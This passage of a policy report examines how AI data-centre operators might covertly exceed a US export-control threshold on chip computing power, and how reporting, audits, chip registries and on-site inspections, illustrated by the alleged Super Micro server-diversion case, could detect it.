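| Add chips of non-US make | More servers, often of a different design | Foreign sales and import records | Depends on whether the chips count | Rises, mostly for separate jobs |
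| Shift capacity to a covered customer | None | Contracts, bills, user accounts and job logs | Rises, although the site's total does not | Rises for that customer only |

#### Replacing old chips

Consider a data centre with 250 servers, each holding eight A100s, all rented to Chinese companies. Its 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of 9,984,000, comfortably below the limit. An H100 has more than three times the TPP of an A100, so replacing the eight chips in one server, or the server itself, adds 86,656:

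23 servers replaced: 11,977,088 TPP

24 servers replaced: 12,063,744 TPP

The operator passes the limit after replacing fewer than a tenth of its servers. Replacing all of them would bring the total to 31,648,000, more than two and a half times the limit, with the same number of servers and chips. The building would need enough power and cooling for the new equipment, and the operator would be left with the old chips. Records of their resale or disposal may be the best sign that a replacement took place, especially if the operator does not disclose buying the new ones.

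Replacing computers is too common to be suspicious in itself. One maker of high-end computers told Goodman and colleagues that customers removed half of its systems within four years of installing them. As chips improve, an installation needs fewer of them to reach a fixed limit. In January, BIS (2026) began to consider case by case, under certain conditions, exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. An installation would need only 572 chips rated just under that figure to pass 12 million TPP, compared with 759 H100s.

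TPP can also miss an improvement altogether. Replacing H100s with H200s, for example, gives the installation faster memory but leaves its total unchanged.

#### Linking two sites

An operator with two sites that are each below the limit can pass it without buying any chips by running them as one. The operator may need to install new optical fibre and switches, or, if the sites already have a fast connection, only software that treats their chips as a shared pool.

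How much the link improves usable performance depends on the work, as it did for the workstation clusters of the 1990s. An operator that answers users' questions with a finished model can send each request to whichever site is free. Training one model across both sites is harder because the chips must exchange intermediate results. A 400-gigabit optical connection carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, far less than the 400 gigabytes per second that a single H800 can exchange with its neighbours even under Nvidia's cap. Distance also adds delay, because light takes about half a millisecond to cross 100 kilometres of fibre. Operators can install many connections in parallel and train in a way that exchanges data between sites less often, but neither measure removes the delay.

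Large companies now have ordinary commercial reasons to build such links. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest installations are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join sites across regions. A new high-capacity link between two data centres is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to pass a threshold. Logs showing one job running at both sites would be much stronger evidence.

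#### Adding chips of non-US make

Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls cover some foreign-made chips, even those sold under a foreign brand, because their production depends on US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the new regulations keep this rule in force worldwide. US chips also remain controlled when an operator combines them with foreign-made items, however small a share of the installation the US chips make up.

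It is less clear whether a chip really outside US jurisdiction adds to the 12 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as computing power "based on U.S. technology", which suggests that only chips subject to US rules count. But Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of the computing power a data centre provides, which could include every chip in the building.

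Whether the limit counts all chips or only US-controlled ones could decide whether an operator needs a licence. Suppose a data centre serves Chinese customers with 700 H100s and 200 foreign chips outside US jurisdiction, each with a TPP of 5,000. The H100s have a total TPP of 11,076,800, which is below the limit, and the foreign chips raise it to 12,076,800, which is above. If all chips count, the operator could pass a US threshold by buying chips that need no US licence, and their seller would have no US paperwork to file. If only US-controlled chips count, the operator could keep adding foreign ones indefinitely without passing the limit.

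Huawei's Ascend chips carry a separate legal risk. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS considers the 910B, 910C and 910D likely to have been developed or produced in breach of US controls. Using them therefore risks breaking a general prohibition on dealing in items connected with a violation, whatever the installation's total TPP.

Usable performance would rise, but probably by less than the chips' combined ratings imply. Chips from different makers usually need different software, and a job split between them can run only as fast as the slower chips. An operator would more likely give each type separate jobs.

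#### Shifting capacity to a covered customer

An operator with 2,000 H100s might rent 750 of them to a Chinese company, for a total of 11,868,000 TPP, and the rest to customers elsewhere. If it then reassigns two more servers to the Chinese company, the total rises to 12,121,184 TPP through a change of use rather than a covert upgrade.

Reassigning servers is also the fastest route and the easiest to reverse. An operator can often do it by changing a setting, then change it back when demand falls. A count taken on one day could miss a larger allocation the week before, so an investigator would need records covering the whole period. The customer named in those records may be a reseller acting for someone else, and the rule covers such indirect access too. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the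 rest. This would also make later checks easier, because a transfer between the two groups would stand out.

Operators that were already above the limit when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue. An operator that supplies 900 H100s to Chinese companies could presumably cut the number to 758 instead. The other 142 would still be in the building, available to the same customers at short notice.

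### Has anyone been caught?

No public case appears to show an owner buying an installation below a US threshold and then secretly enlarging it past the limit. The known violations of the 1990s mostly involved whole computers that companies exported without a licence or that reached the wrong buyer. A closer case involved a component, a Digital Equipment vector processor that Lansing Technologies, a New York company, exported to China without a licence in 1992. The company pleaded guilty in June 1997, but the offence was the export itself, so the case does not establish whether the buyer used the processor to upgrade an existing computer.

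The evidence is clearer that organisations in China and Russia built powerful systems from parts. In 1997, China unveiled the Galaxy III, a 10,000 MTOPS computer based on Western microprocessors. By 1995, Russia's Kvant research institute had combined 32 Intel i860 processors in a design that could accommodate 512, and it reportedly planned to double the number soon. These examples confirm that the technical skills existed, but the institutes built the machines themselves rather than enlarging a system that a US exporter had declared at a lower level.

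Sales figures do not show whether buyers of small systems intend to expand them. Between January and September 1998, US exporters notified the government of plans to send China 434 computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. About three-quarters of the machines that exporters reported over roughly the same period were rated below 4,000. A machine's rating at sale is the same whether the buyer needs only a small system or plans to expand it.

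The absence of a public case is weak evidence that covert upgrades were rare, since US officials inspected very few of these computers after delivery. Many owners may also have had little reason to hide an upgrade, because a cluster of uncontrolled computers could give them similar performance for some tasks. The limit on data centres had been in force for just over two weeks by early December 2026, which is too short a record to support a conclusion.

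## What must sellers and operators report before and after delivery?

Most reporting duties apply before a computer or chip leaves the seller, while officials can still refuse permission. Upgrades come later, sometimes years later, and the owner may be the only one who knows about them. The US rules of 2026 place more duties on operators than the 1990s rules did, but they still rely heavily on operators to report their own changes.

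### Records and notices in the 1990s

From 1996, US exporters had to keep records of their high-performance computer sales. These records could help investigators after a sale, but they didn't give officials a chance to stop it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 gave them that chance by requiring ten days' notice before sales above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries.

Exporters then notified the government of 938 proposed exports, and officials allowed most of them without a licence. In an audit published in September 1999, GAO examined whether the notices had led to licence applications and how the Commerce Department was checking computers after delivery. Even a notice that drew no objection gave the government a dated record of the sale, which an inspector could later compare with the machine on site. But nobody had to update that record when the owner added processors, the weakness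 already identified in the 1998 Defense Department study.

The data were least reliable where manufacturers sold through resellers. A manufacturer might know only which dealer had bought a computer, not where the computer was. AI chips reach their users through similar chains. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that some customers buy from Nvidia itself, some from server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and others from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. They consider it unfeasible to follow every chip through every sale because the resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world.

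### When only the operator knows

A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" that its chips are for a data centre above the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster says this means knowledge at the time of the transaction.

In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer it if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller must ask questions if an order has a suspicious feature, known as a red flag, such as a mismatch with the buyer's stated needs or a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. Companies also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

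Suppose a supplier sells 60 eight-chip H100 servers to a Japanese operator that says it serves local banks. The servers have an aggregate TPP of 7,595,520, and nothing about the order looks odd. Two years later, the operator buys 40 more servers from another supplier and rents all 100 to a Chinese company, bringing the aggregate TPP to 12,659,200. The first supplier had no knowledge of this plan when it sold the servers, so it did not breach section 744.24. If one of its salespeople had seen a draft contract for the Chinese deal before the sale, the supplier would probably have needed a licence.

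The second supplier is in the same position as the first if the operator told it nothing. That leaves the duty with the operator, which has the information. The operator must apply for a licence before it supplies more than the limit, and the new use can count as a transfer within the country even if the chips stay in their racks. However, an operator that intends to hide an upgrade will not apply.

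BIS can punish such an operator if it finds out. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, while a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and extradition. In either case, officials first need evidence from a source other than the operator's own filings.

The 90-day deadline for data centres already above the limit works as a one-off declaration. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", a threat that will matter most to operators that expect to need more US chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, and they could give it a first list of large suppliers and a baseline for judging later growth. If an operator does not apply, however, BIS cannot tell from that alone whether the operator was never above the limit, has reduced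 its supply or is concealing it. BIS also warns of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements.

### What sellers must find out about buyers

The due diligence that section 744.24 requires covers direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or Country Group D:5. It can prevent a sale to a front company. Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the names of the buyer's ultimate owners and executives, its facility addresses and its intended use of the chips. Commercial software could then search company records for hidden links, but it would miss some well-concealed owners because the data are incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald say these checks can screen buyers before export but cannot monitor them continuously afterward.

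The addresses could still help detect an upgrade made in instalments. Under the proposal, exporters would upload their customer reports to a BIS platform, labelled by customer and facility, and the platform would compare them with licences and shipping records. Grouping the sales by site would show officials the total that no single supplier can see, provided the operator gave every supplier the same correct address.

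BIS already holds some of the data it would need, because exporters generally file details of each shipment from the United States electronically before it leaves. But the filings record only what suppliers have shipped, so they do not show which chips a site has since sold, scrapped or moved. They may also omit servers shipped directly from a factory in one foreign country to a data centre in another.

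In Indonesia and the four other countries where advanced chips need a licence in any quantity, exporters can supply US-headquartered companies without one only if they meet certain reporting requirements. These sales therefore leave a government record even though no official has to approve them.

### Laboratory tests before export

For H200-class chips, the rules require a test as well as paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau if, among other conditions, an outside laboratory in the United States checks every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of connections to other chips and in-package memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the licence application.

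The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time, and exporters that use it must then find another before they can benefit from case-by-case review again.

Although the rule covers "every shipment", the laboratory can test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip, with no minimum sample size. A small sample is enough to show that a whole model is faster than its specification, but it could easily miss a few faster chips among normal ones. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 exceeded their rating and the laboratory tested 50 at random, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10.

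A performance test could also miss circuits that the manufacturer has switched off. For example, an ordinary test of the CMP 170HX mining card as sold would not have found its disabled memory. To find unused capacity, a laboratory would have to examine the package or the design as well as run the chip. The test is more useful as a baseline, because an inspector could later compare a chip's performance with the laboratory's certified figures.

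The application must also list the intended remote users of the chips who have links to China, Macau or six other countries, and describe how the buyer will keep out prohibited users. A customer who first rents the chips a year later would not be on that list. Tang and Tran (2026) mainly object that the conditions are difficult to audit once the chips are in China, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Buyers can redirect the chips, and shell companies can hide who benefits. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese organisations buy just under a million H200s, so an auditor might have to track roughly that many chips.

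### Inventories at approved data centres

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let data centres in specified destinations apply for advance approval under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, so that trusted operators could receive controlled equipment more quickly. Approved operators must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require other operators to keep such logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the requirement to them.

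The data-centre programme has probably survived the changes of November 2026. A new rule that month rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced, but the programme began under an earlier rule. Avellar and Grunewald described its reporting duties as current in September 2026.

An honest half-yearly report would reveal added or missing chips within about six months. A report that gave only the number of chips on its closing date could miss a temporary upgrade, such as 200 chips installed in February and removed in May, before the June count. A dated log of every arrival and removal would show such an upgrade. However, the operators most likely to hide an upgrade would probably not volunteer for this level of scrutiny.

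The table compares what the duties would reveal about later changes to an installation.

| Duty | Added chips | Change of use | Diversion | When officials would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day notice from 1998 | Only if the new parts rated above 2,000 MTOPS by themselves | No | No | Before shipment |
| Operator's licence under section 744.24 | If the operator applies | If the operator applies | Unlikely | Before the change |
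| Supplier's due diligence | If the supplier asks about the whole site | If the buyer already plans it | If the order looks suspicious | Before a sale, if the supplier reports it |
| Laboratory test of H200-class chips | No, but it gives a baseline for detecting altered chips | No | No | At a later inspection |
| Approved data centre's log and reports | Yes, if complete | No | Yes, if complete | Within about six months |

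A supplier might learn of a planned change of use before a sale. After the chips are installed, the only duty in the table that would disclose such a change is the operator's own duty to apply for a licence.

### Auditing what each customer receives

When an operator reassigns chips from one customer to another, the best evidence is in its own accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing capacity that cloud providers allocate to each customer. The provider would compile its billing records, its usage data and its allocation logs, which record the chips that its software assigned to each job or account. It would then calculate how much computing each customer had used:

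computing used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer used. A provider that cannot measure it can assume a standard value or estimate it from power consumption. The provider would send the results to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule appeared, and this formula measures something different from the new limit. It gives the total work done over a period, whereas aggregate TPP measures the capacity available at one time. Compare two customers that each use their chips at 40 per cent of peak speed:

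900 H100s for 30 days: about 9.2 × 10²³ operations, 14,241,600 aggregate TPP

450 H100s for 60 days: about 9.2 × 10²³ operations, 7,120,800 aggregate TPP

The customers do the same amount of work, but only the first receives more than 12,000,000 TPP. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the distinction and say that a cap on provision requires measuring capacity. An audit under section 744.24 should therefore determine the largest number of chips that covered customers had at any one time.

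A half-yearly average would not be enough because it can hide a peak. If a Chinese company rented 600 H100s for five months and 1,200 for one month, its average would be 700 chips, or 11,076,800 TPP, but in the busiest month it would have had 18,988,800 TPP. The allocation logs would show this peak if the provider kept them for the whole period, and the bills should show a matching increase.

The same records can reveal undeclared hardware. If a provider declares 900 chips but its logs show 1,000 assigned at the same moment, it either has extra chips or is using chips at another site.

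The audit depends on the provider's honesty, because the provider compiles the records. An auditor can make falsification harder by comparing the logs with bank payments and the customers' own invoices. If the named customer is a reseller, the auditor would also need to know who owns it and who its customers are.

Allocation records also give little indication of what the chips are used for. If a Chinese retailer that rents chips under the exemption for recommender systems began training a general-purpose model on them, the number of chips and the monthly bill could stay the same. Comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for other cases, would not help because recommender systems fit a retailer's business.

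Customers can also divide their work among providers. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of several unlinked data centres, auditors would correctly find each one below the limit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious patterns, as banks do to detect fraud. Members of a working group quoted by Tang and Tran thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower.

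A tenth of the November limit is 1,200,000 TPP, or about 75 H100s. Monitoring at that level would cover many more lawful customers, including academic researchers and start-ups. To connect the accounts, providers would have to compare details such as payments, identities and the timing of use, which raises questions about who may see the data and how long they may keep it. Other members of the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would still affect few people, since ordinary research and commercial work needs far less computing than training a leading model.

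### A registry of chips

BIS could also track individual chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally covering sales between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. Officials could pick registered chips at random and ask their owners to bring them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. If an owner missed the deadline, the chips might have been diverted.

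If the registry also recorded where owners kept their chips, BIS could add up the TPP at each site and compare it with the limit. A data centre with 758 registered H100s would attract attention if someone registered one more there. An owner planning a covert upgrade would leave the new chips unregistered or register them at another site. Investigators could still trace them through the previous owner's entry if that owner could no longer produce the chips or prove a sale.

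The registry would have to allow for ordinary repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an installation of 759 chips would need three or four replacements a year. A single unfamiliar serial number is therefore weak evidence of an upgrade, but a hundred would be hard to explain as repairs.

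The larger difficulty is keeping the entries correct after resale. A US company has obvious reasons to comply with a BIS requirement, but a small reseller abroad may not know about it or may ignore it. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would cooperate enough to make a worldwide registry possible. A partial registry would still help trace chips to the last owner who registered them.

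### Who would check the reports?

BIS has limited means to examine all this information. Avellar and Grunewald attribute many of its enforcement problems to a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they do not expect even the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal 2027 to be enough. The agency's workload is also growing. BIS estimated that the January rule on H200-class chips would bring about 100 more licence applications a year, and it will also have to handle applications under section 744.24.

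Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that do not require many more government staff. Software could compare shipping documents and flag missing reports, leaving officials to review the suspicious cases. Private auditors accredited by BIS could check company records and visit sites. No such accreditation system exists yet, but the independence rules for the January laboratories offer a possible model.

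An auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to report that company. BIS could reduce this problem by selecting the auditor itself, rechecking some of its work and withdrawing accreditation for poor audits. Exporters and operators would probably pay for the audits and eventually pass the cost on to their customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting capacity audits to customers above a set level of use in high-risk countries, which would reduce the cost but leave smaller rentals unchecked.

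Confidentiality is a further objection. Allocation logs can reveal a provider's customers and when they are running large projects. Auditors would also need shipping data that the government keeps confidential for commercial and national-security reasons. A secure system could give each auditor only the records for one case, though that would make it harder to notice patterns across companies.

Outside the United States, a private auditor has no automatic right to enter a building or demand documents. BIS can make access a condition of a licence, and members of the working group whom Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to attach auditing requirements to exports of controlled systems. This works less well for chips already abroad, especially if their owner does not plan to buy more. It could also discourage future purchases, because closer monitoring raises foreign governments'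 fears of espionage and gives them another reason to build up their own supply of chips.

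## What can an inspector establish on site?

An inspector who walks through a data centre can find unreported servers, provided the owner opens every room. US officials have long visited exported equipment after delivery, a practice called post-shipment verification. Its purpose is to confirm that the equipment is where it should be, so it suits the search for diverted computers. Upgrades are harder to find this way, because everything the exporter delivered may still be in place and the inspector has to discover what the owner has added.

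### The record for fiscal 1998

The law that introduced the ten-day notices also required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. US companies exported 390 of them in fiscal 1998. By September 1999, according to GAO, the department had completed checks on 104, or about 27 per cent, all with favourable results. A favourable result meant that someone had seen the computer during a site visit and that nothing conflicted with the terms of its export.

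This record is clean partly because the department left unfinished checks out of the 104. Those checks had found that two computers might have gone to a military user in apparent violation of the rules, and the department opened an investigation.

The 104 computers checked were not a random sample either. If they had been, finding no diversions among them would have given 95 per cent confidence that fewer than ten of the 390 had been diverted. But nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers had gone to China, where US officials had the least access.

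The law set no deadline for completing a check. A late visit can help detect upgrades, because an official is more likely to see added processors after two years than after two months. However, the official would have to count the processors, which officials did not usually do on visits in the 1990s.

### What a visit proved

US officials agreed with GAO in 1998 that the visits, as traditionally conducted, established only that a computer was physically present. That was enough to rule out diversion of the machine itself. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories said that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the visiting officials couldn't determine this, partly because they had no computer-specific training. Experts could have learned more from the data inside the machine, but that would have been expensive and much more intrusive.

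An official who checks only a computer's location will also miss upgrades. A multiprocessor cabinet can look the same from the outside with eight processors as with sixteen, so the official would report a favourable result in both cases. A trained official could open the cabinet, or restart the computer and read the list of processors it detects.

GAO asked government agencies whether countries of concern had increased the performance of exported US computers in violation of the rules. The agencies provided no evidence of such upgrades, but officials had not designed their visits to find added processors. Embassy staff had checked only 20 digital computers in three years, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 visits to high-performance computers in 1997.

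The buyer's name led to the discovery of one diversion in China. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the machine went to a different institute in Changsha. A US Commerce Department official asked the US embassy about the Changsha institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to recover the computer. China's trade ministry later said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997.

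### China's six-month limit

China had refused such visits since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to allow them, but on terms that the congressional committee investigating its acquisition of US technology called "wholly inadequate". According to the committee, China treated US requests as non-binding and decided whether and when a check would take place. One of its own ministries would carry out the check, and US diplomats could attend only by invitation. China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived.

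The committee's account may slightly understate US attendance at the checks. A senior Commerce official said the US commercial attaché was present when the Chinese ministry conducted them. The Clinton administration kept the agreement secret because it expected China to object to publication.

The six-month limit on inspections was the biggest obstacle to detecting upgrades. In the earlier example, a computer arrives with eight processors and would exceed the licence limit with ten. An inspector who visits in the fifth month finds eight, as the exporter declared. The buyer adds two more in the seventh month, after the inspection period has permanently closed. Even a perfect inspection in the fifth month could only provide a baseline for a second visit, which the terms did not allow.

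A buyer who knew the terms could wait before upgrading. Waiting would help less with diversion, because a computer that never reached its stated address would be missing from the first day.

Few visits took place even within the six months. By 12 November 1998, the department had completed one check in China under the agreement, and another was pending. GAO reports that the department considered it futile to request visits to computers that had arrived before the agreement or that lacked an end-user certificate from the Chinese government. US officials planned to tell exporters to obtain these certificates, but the Chinese office that would issue them reportedly had a staff of five.

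China did not let US officials make the visits, and neither did Britain, France or Germany, though the three European governments did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. This arrangement can work well if the host government shares the aim of the controls, but it is much weaker if that government wants the buyer to have the faster computer.

### Safeguard plans

For sensitive buyers, the US government could attach stricter conditions, called safeguard plans, to an export licence. These could limit access to the computer and require someone to inspect its logs and outputs. The buyer might also have to allow remote electronic monitoring or accept visits at short notice, during which officials or the exporter's staff would review the programs on the machine.

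These measures could have revealed an upgrade as well as a forbidden use. If a log showed a job running on twelve processors in a computer delivered with eight, the owner would have had to explain the other four. A visit at short notice would have left little time to remove extra boards. Remote monitoring could have covered the months after an inspector left.

The government made little use of the plans. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and considered the plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility. An exporter's engineers understood the computer better than an embassy official could, but the exporter wanted to keep its customer and might have sold the upgrade itself.

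The poor record of the 1990s is therefore mainly evidence about basic visits. It doesn't show that the stricter measures would have failed, because officials hardly tried them.

### Inspecting a data centre today

The operator described earlier rents 94 eight-chip H100 servers to Chinese companies. Its 752 chips are one server short of the November 2026 limit. If the operator agreed to inspections and its government allowed them, an inspector would want to know whether it had added a server, put stronger chips into the existing servers or filled an undeclared room with servers.

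The inspection starts with the declared inventory, which lists every server and chip by serial number and position. The operator should also supply a floor plan and a network diagram. The operator should hand over all three before learning which items the inspector will examine, because it could otherwise correct the list to match those items.

The inspector can next count the servers. The declared equipment fills 24 racks at four servers to a rack, so one walk through the building is enough to count them all and detect even one server beyond the declared 94. Sampling would be a poor substitute, because a random sample of 50 of the 760 chips would have only about a 42 per cent chance of including one from the extra server.

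The inspector then compares serial numbers with the inventory and the manufacturer's records. If the operator has replaced an H100 with a stronger chip, the new chip's number should belong to a different model, or at least be missing from the inventory. If the operator has added a server with a copied number, that number would appear twice. Because people can move or forge labels, the inspector should also read the serial number stored electronically on the chip.

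Checking a chip while it is powered on gives better evidence of its identity than reading its label. Through attestation, a chip can respond to a new challenge using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Copying the label does not copy the key, and a dummy with no working chip cannot respond.

A performance test compares the chip's speed with that of its declared model. A chip with a TPP of 20,000 could be about 26 per cent faster than an H100 at 16-bit work, and that difference should be noticeable if the inspector runs the same trusted program on both. A 2 per cent rise in clock speed would be much harder to distinguish from normal variation.

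The test also proves only that a chip is at least as fast as the measured speed. An owner could slow a faster chip to match the performance of an H100 during the visit, so the inspector needs to identify the chip as well as measure its speed.

Finally, the inspector compares the network plan with the actual cables and switches. In a common design, each H100 has its own network port for exchanging data with chips in other servers. The declared installation would then use 752 ports, and a ninety-fifth server would raise the number to 760. Cables that pass through a wall may lead to another room, and a high-capacity line out of the building may link the installation to another site.

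An undeclared room could have a separate network, so no network cable would lead to it. Its chips could still count towards the limit, which covers everything the data centre supplies to Chinese companies. To find the room, the inspector would need to compare the floor plan with the building and have the right to open any door. Electrical panels and cooling pipes may also lead to equipment missing from the plan.

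| Step | Added server in a declared room | Stronger chips in declared servers | Undeclared room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | Provides the baseline | Provides the baseline | Floor plan may have a gap |
| Rack count | Yes | No | Only if the inspector can enter |
| Serial numbers | Yes, if the inspector reads all of them | Yes, unless the operator copied the numbers | No |
| Powered-on attestation | Yes, if every server must answer | Yes, for the chips the inspector checks | No |
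| Performance test | No | Usually, unless the owner slows the chips | No |
| Network plan | Usually | No | Yes, if the room shares the network |

Counting the servers is the cheapest step and the most dependable way to find an added one. Detecting more powerful chips requires electronic checks on individual modules. Finding an undeclared room depends least on technology and most on the inspector's legal right of access.

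Advance notice weakens some of these checks more than others. An operator can restore a chip's normal clock speed in minutes and can disconnect and remove a server within hours. Swapping dozens of chip modules back to the old ones takes longer and risks damage. A week's notice could defeat all three checks, but after a few hours' notice most of the replacement chips would still be in place.

None of the steps would reveal a change of use, for which the inspector would need the allocation logs and bills as well.

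### How many chips to check

An inspector can count all 94 servers but may not have time to test all 752 chips, and paying customers can't use a chip while it is being tested. Testing a random sample can still provide strong evidence.

Suppose that the operator has swapped 40 of the H100s for chips with a TPP of 20,000. The number of chips is still 752, but the total has risen to 12,066,688, which is above the limit. If *N* is the number of chips, *K* the number swapped and *n* the number the inspector checks, the chance of finding at least one swapped chip is:

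P = 1 − [C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)]

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every chip in the sample is an original. For a sample of 50, it works out as follows:

(712 ÷ 752) × (711 ÷ 751) × … × (663 ÷ 703) ≈ 0.059

The first chip checked has a 712 in 752 chance of being an original. If it is, the second has a 711 in 751 chance, and so on to the fiftieth. Multiplying these chances gives about a 6 per cent chance that all fifty are originals. The inspector therefore has about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one swapped chip by checking fewer than 7 per cent of the chips.

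That figure assumes the check can always tell the chips apart. If it recognised a swapped chip only half the time, the probability would fall to about 75 per cent. The figure also assumes that the inspector can reach every chip and that the operator cannot influence which ones are sampled. If the operator could keep the 40 swapped chips out of the sample, for example by saying their servers were under repair, the probability would be zero.

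An operator could pass the limit with fewer swaps by using these stronger chips. Replacing 24 of the H100s would leave the total 128 below 12,000,000, and replacing a twenty-fifth would take it over. A sample of 50 would have about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one of 25 swapped chips. The inspector would have to check 84 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Spreading the sample across more servers also improves the chance of detection, because stronger chips would probably arrive in complete servers. All 40 might therefore be in five of the 94 servers. Testing all 48 chips in six servers would save the inspector time, but would give only about a 29 per cent chance of choosing an affected server. Testing one chip in each of 50 servers would raise the chance to about 98 per cent, with more walking but almost the same number of tests.

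The inspector should pick chips from the racks as well as from the inventory. Asking the operator to produce chips listed in the inventory can reveal that some are missing, but it can't reveal undeclared chips. If the inventory lists 752 chips and the building holds 760, a sample from the inventory can never include the other eight. A sample from the racks can include them, and the inspector would then find that they aren't in the inventory.

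### The Super Micro case

A criminal case made public in March 2026 illustrates how people may try to defeat a physical inspection. Prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers it bought in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

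The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, to mislead the manufacturer's compliance staff. The manufacturer's auditors were meant to see some of them in a rented warehouse in August 2025, and prosecutors have published photographs of those. The defendants allegedly reused some dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

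The indictment alleges that false leases supported the deception by making it look as if the Southeast Asian company had enough data-centre space for its purchases. It also accuses Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor. The broadcaster KEYT reports an allegation that Sun sent photos and videos of the dummy servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the company paid for.

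These allegations concern diversion, but they also bear on covert upgrades. An inspector who only counted the servers and checked their printed serial numbers could have missed the alleged dummies, but one who tried to run them would have found them out. The servers were supposedly in storage, so an inspector would have had to take some to a place with enough power, or insist on seeing them at work in the data centres named in the leases. Testing a few would have been enough. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, switching on five at random would have about a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

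In an upgrade, the false label would be on a working chip more powerful than the declared one. The chip would run normally, so switching it on would not reveal the substitution. The inspector would need proof of identity from the chip itself.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and faces sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

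On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). It adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, and alleges that the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials had already suspected of passing on chips. Shao is a fugitive and Chang also remains at large (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). No court has yet tested the charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao.

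Nvidia put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, apparently because Megaspeed would not open some boxes (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). A supplier can act on such a refusal without proving what the boxes contain. An inspector with no legal right to see everything therefore still has some leverage, as long as the owner wants more chips.

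### Video inspections and return requests

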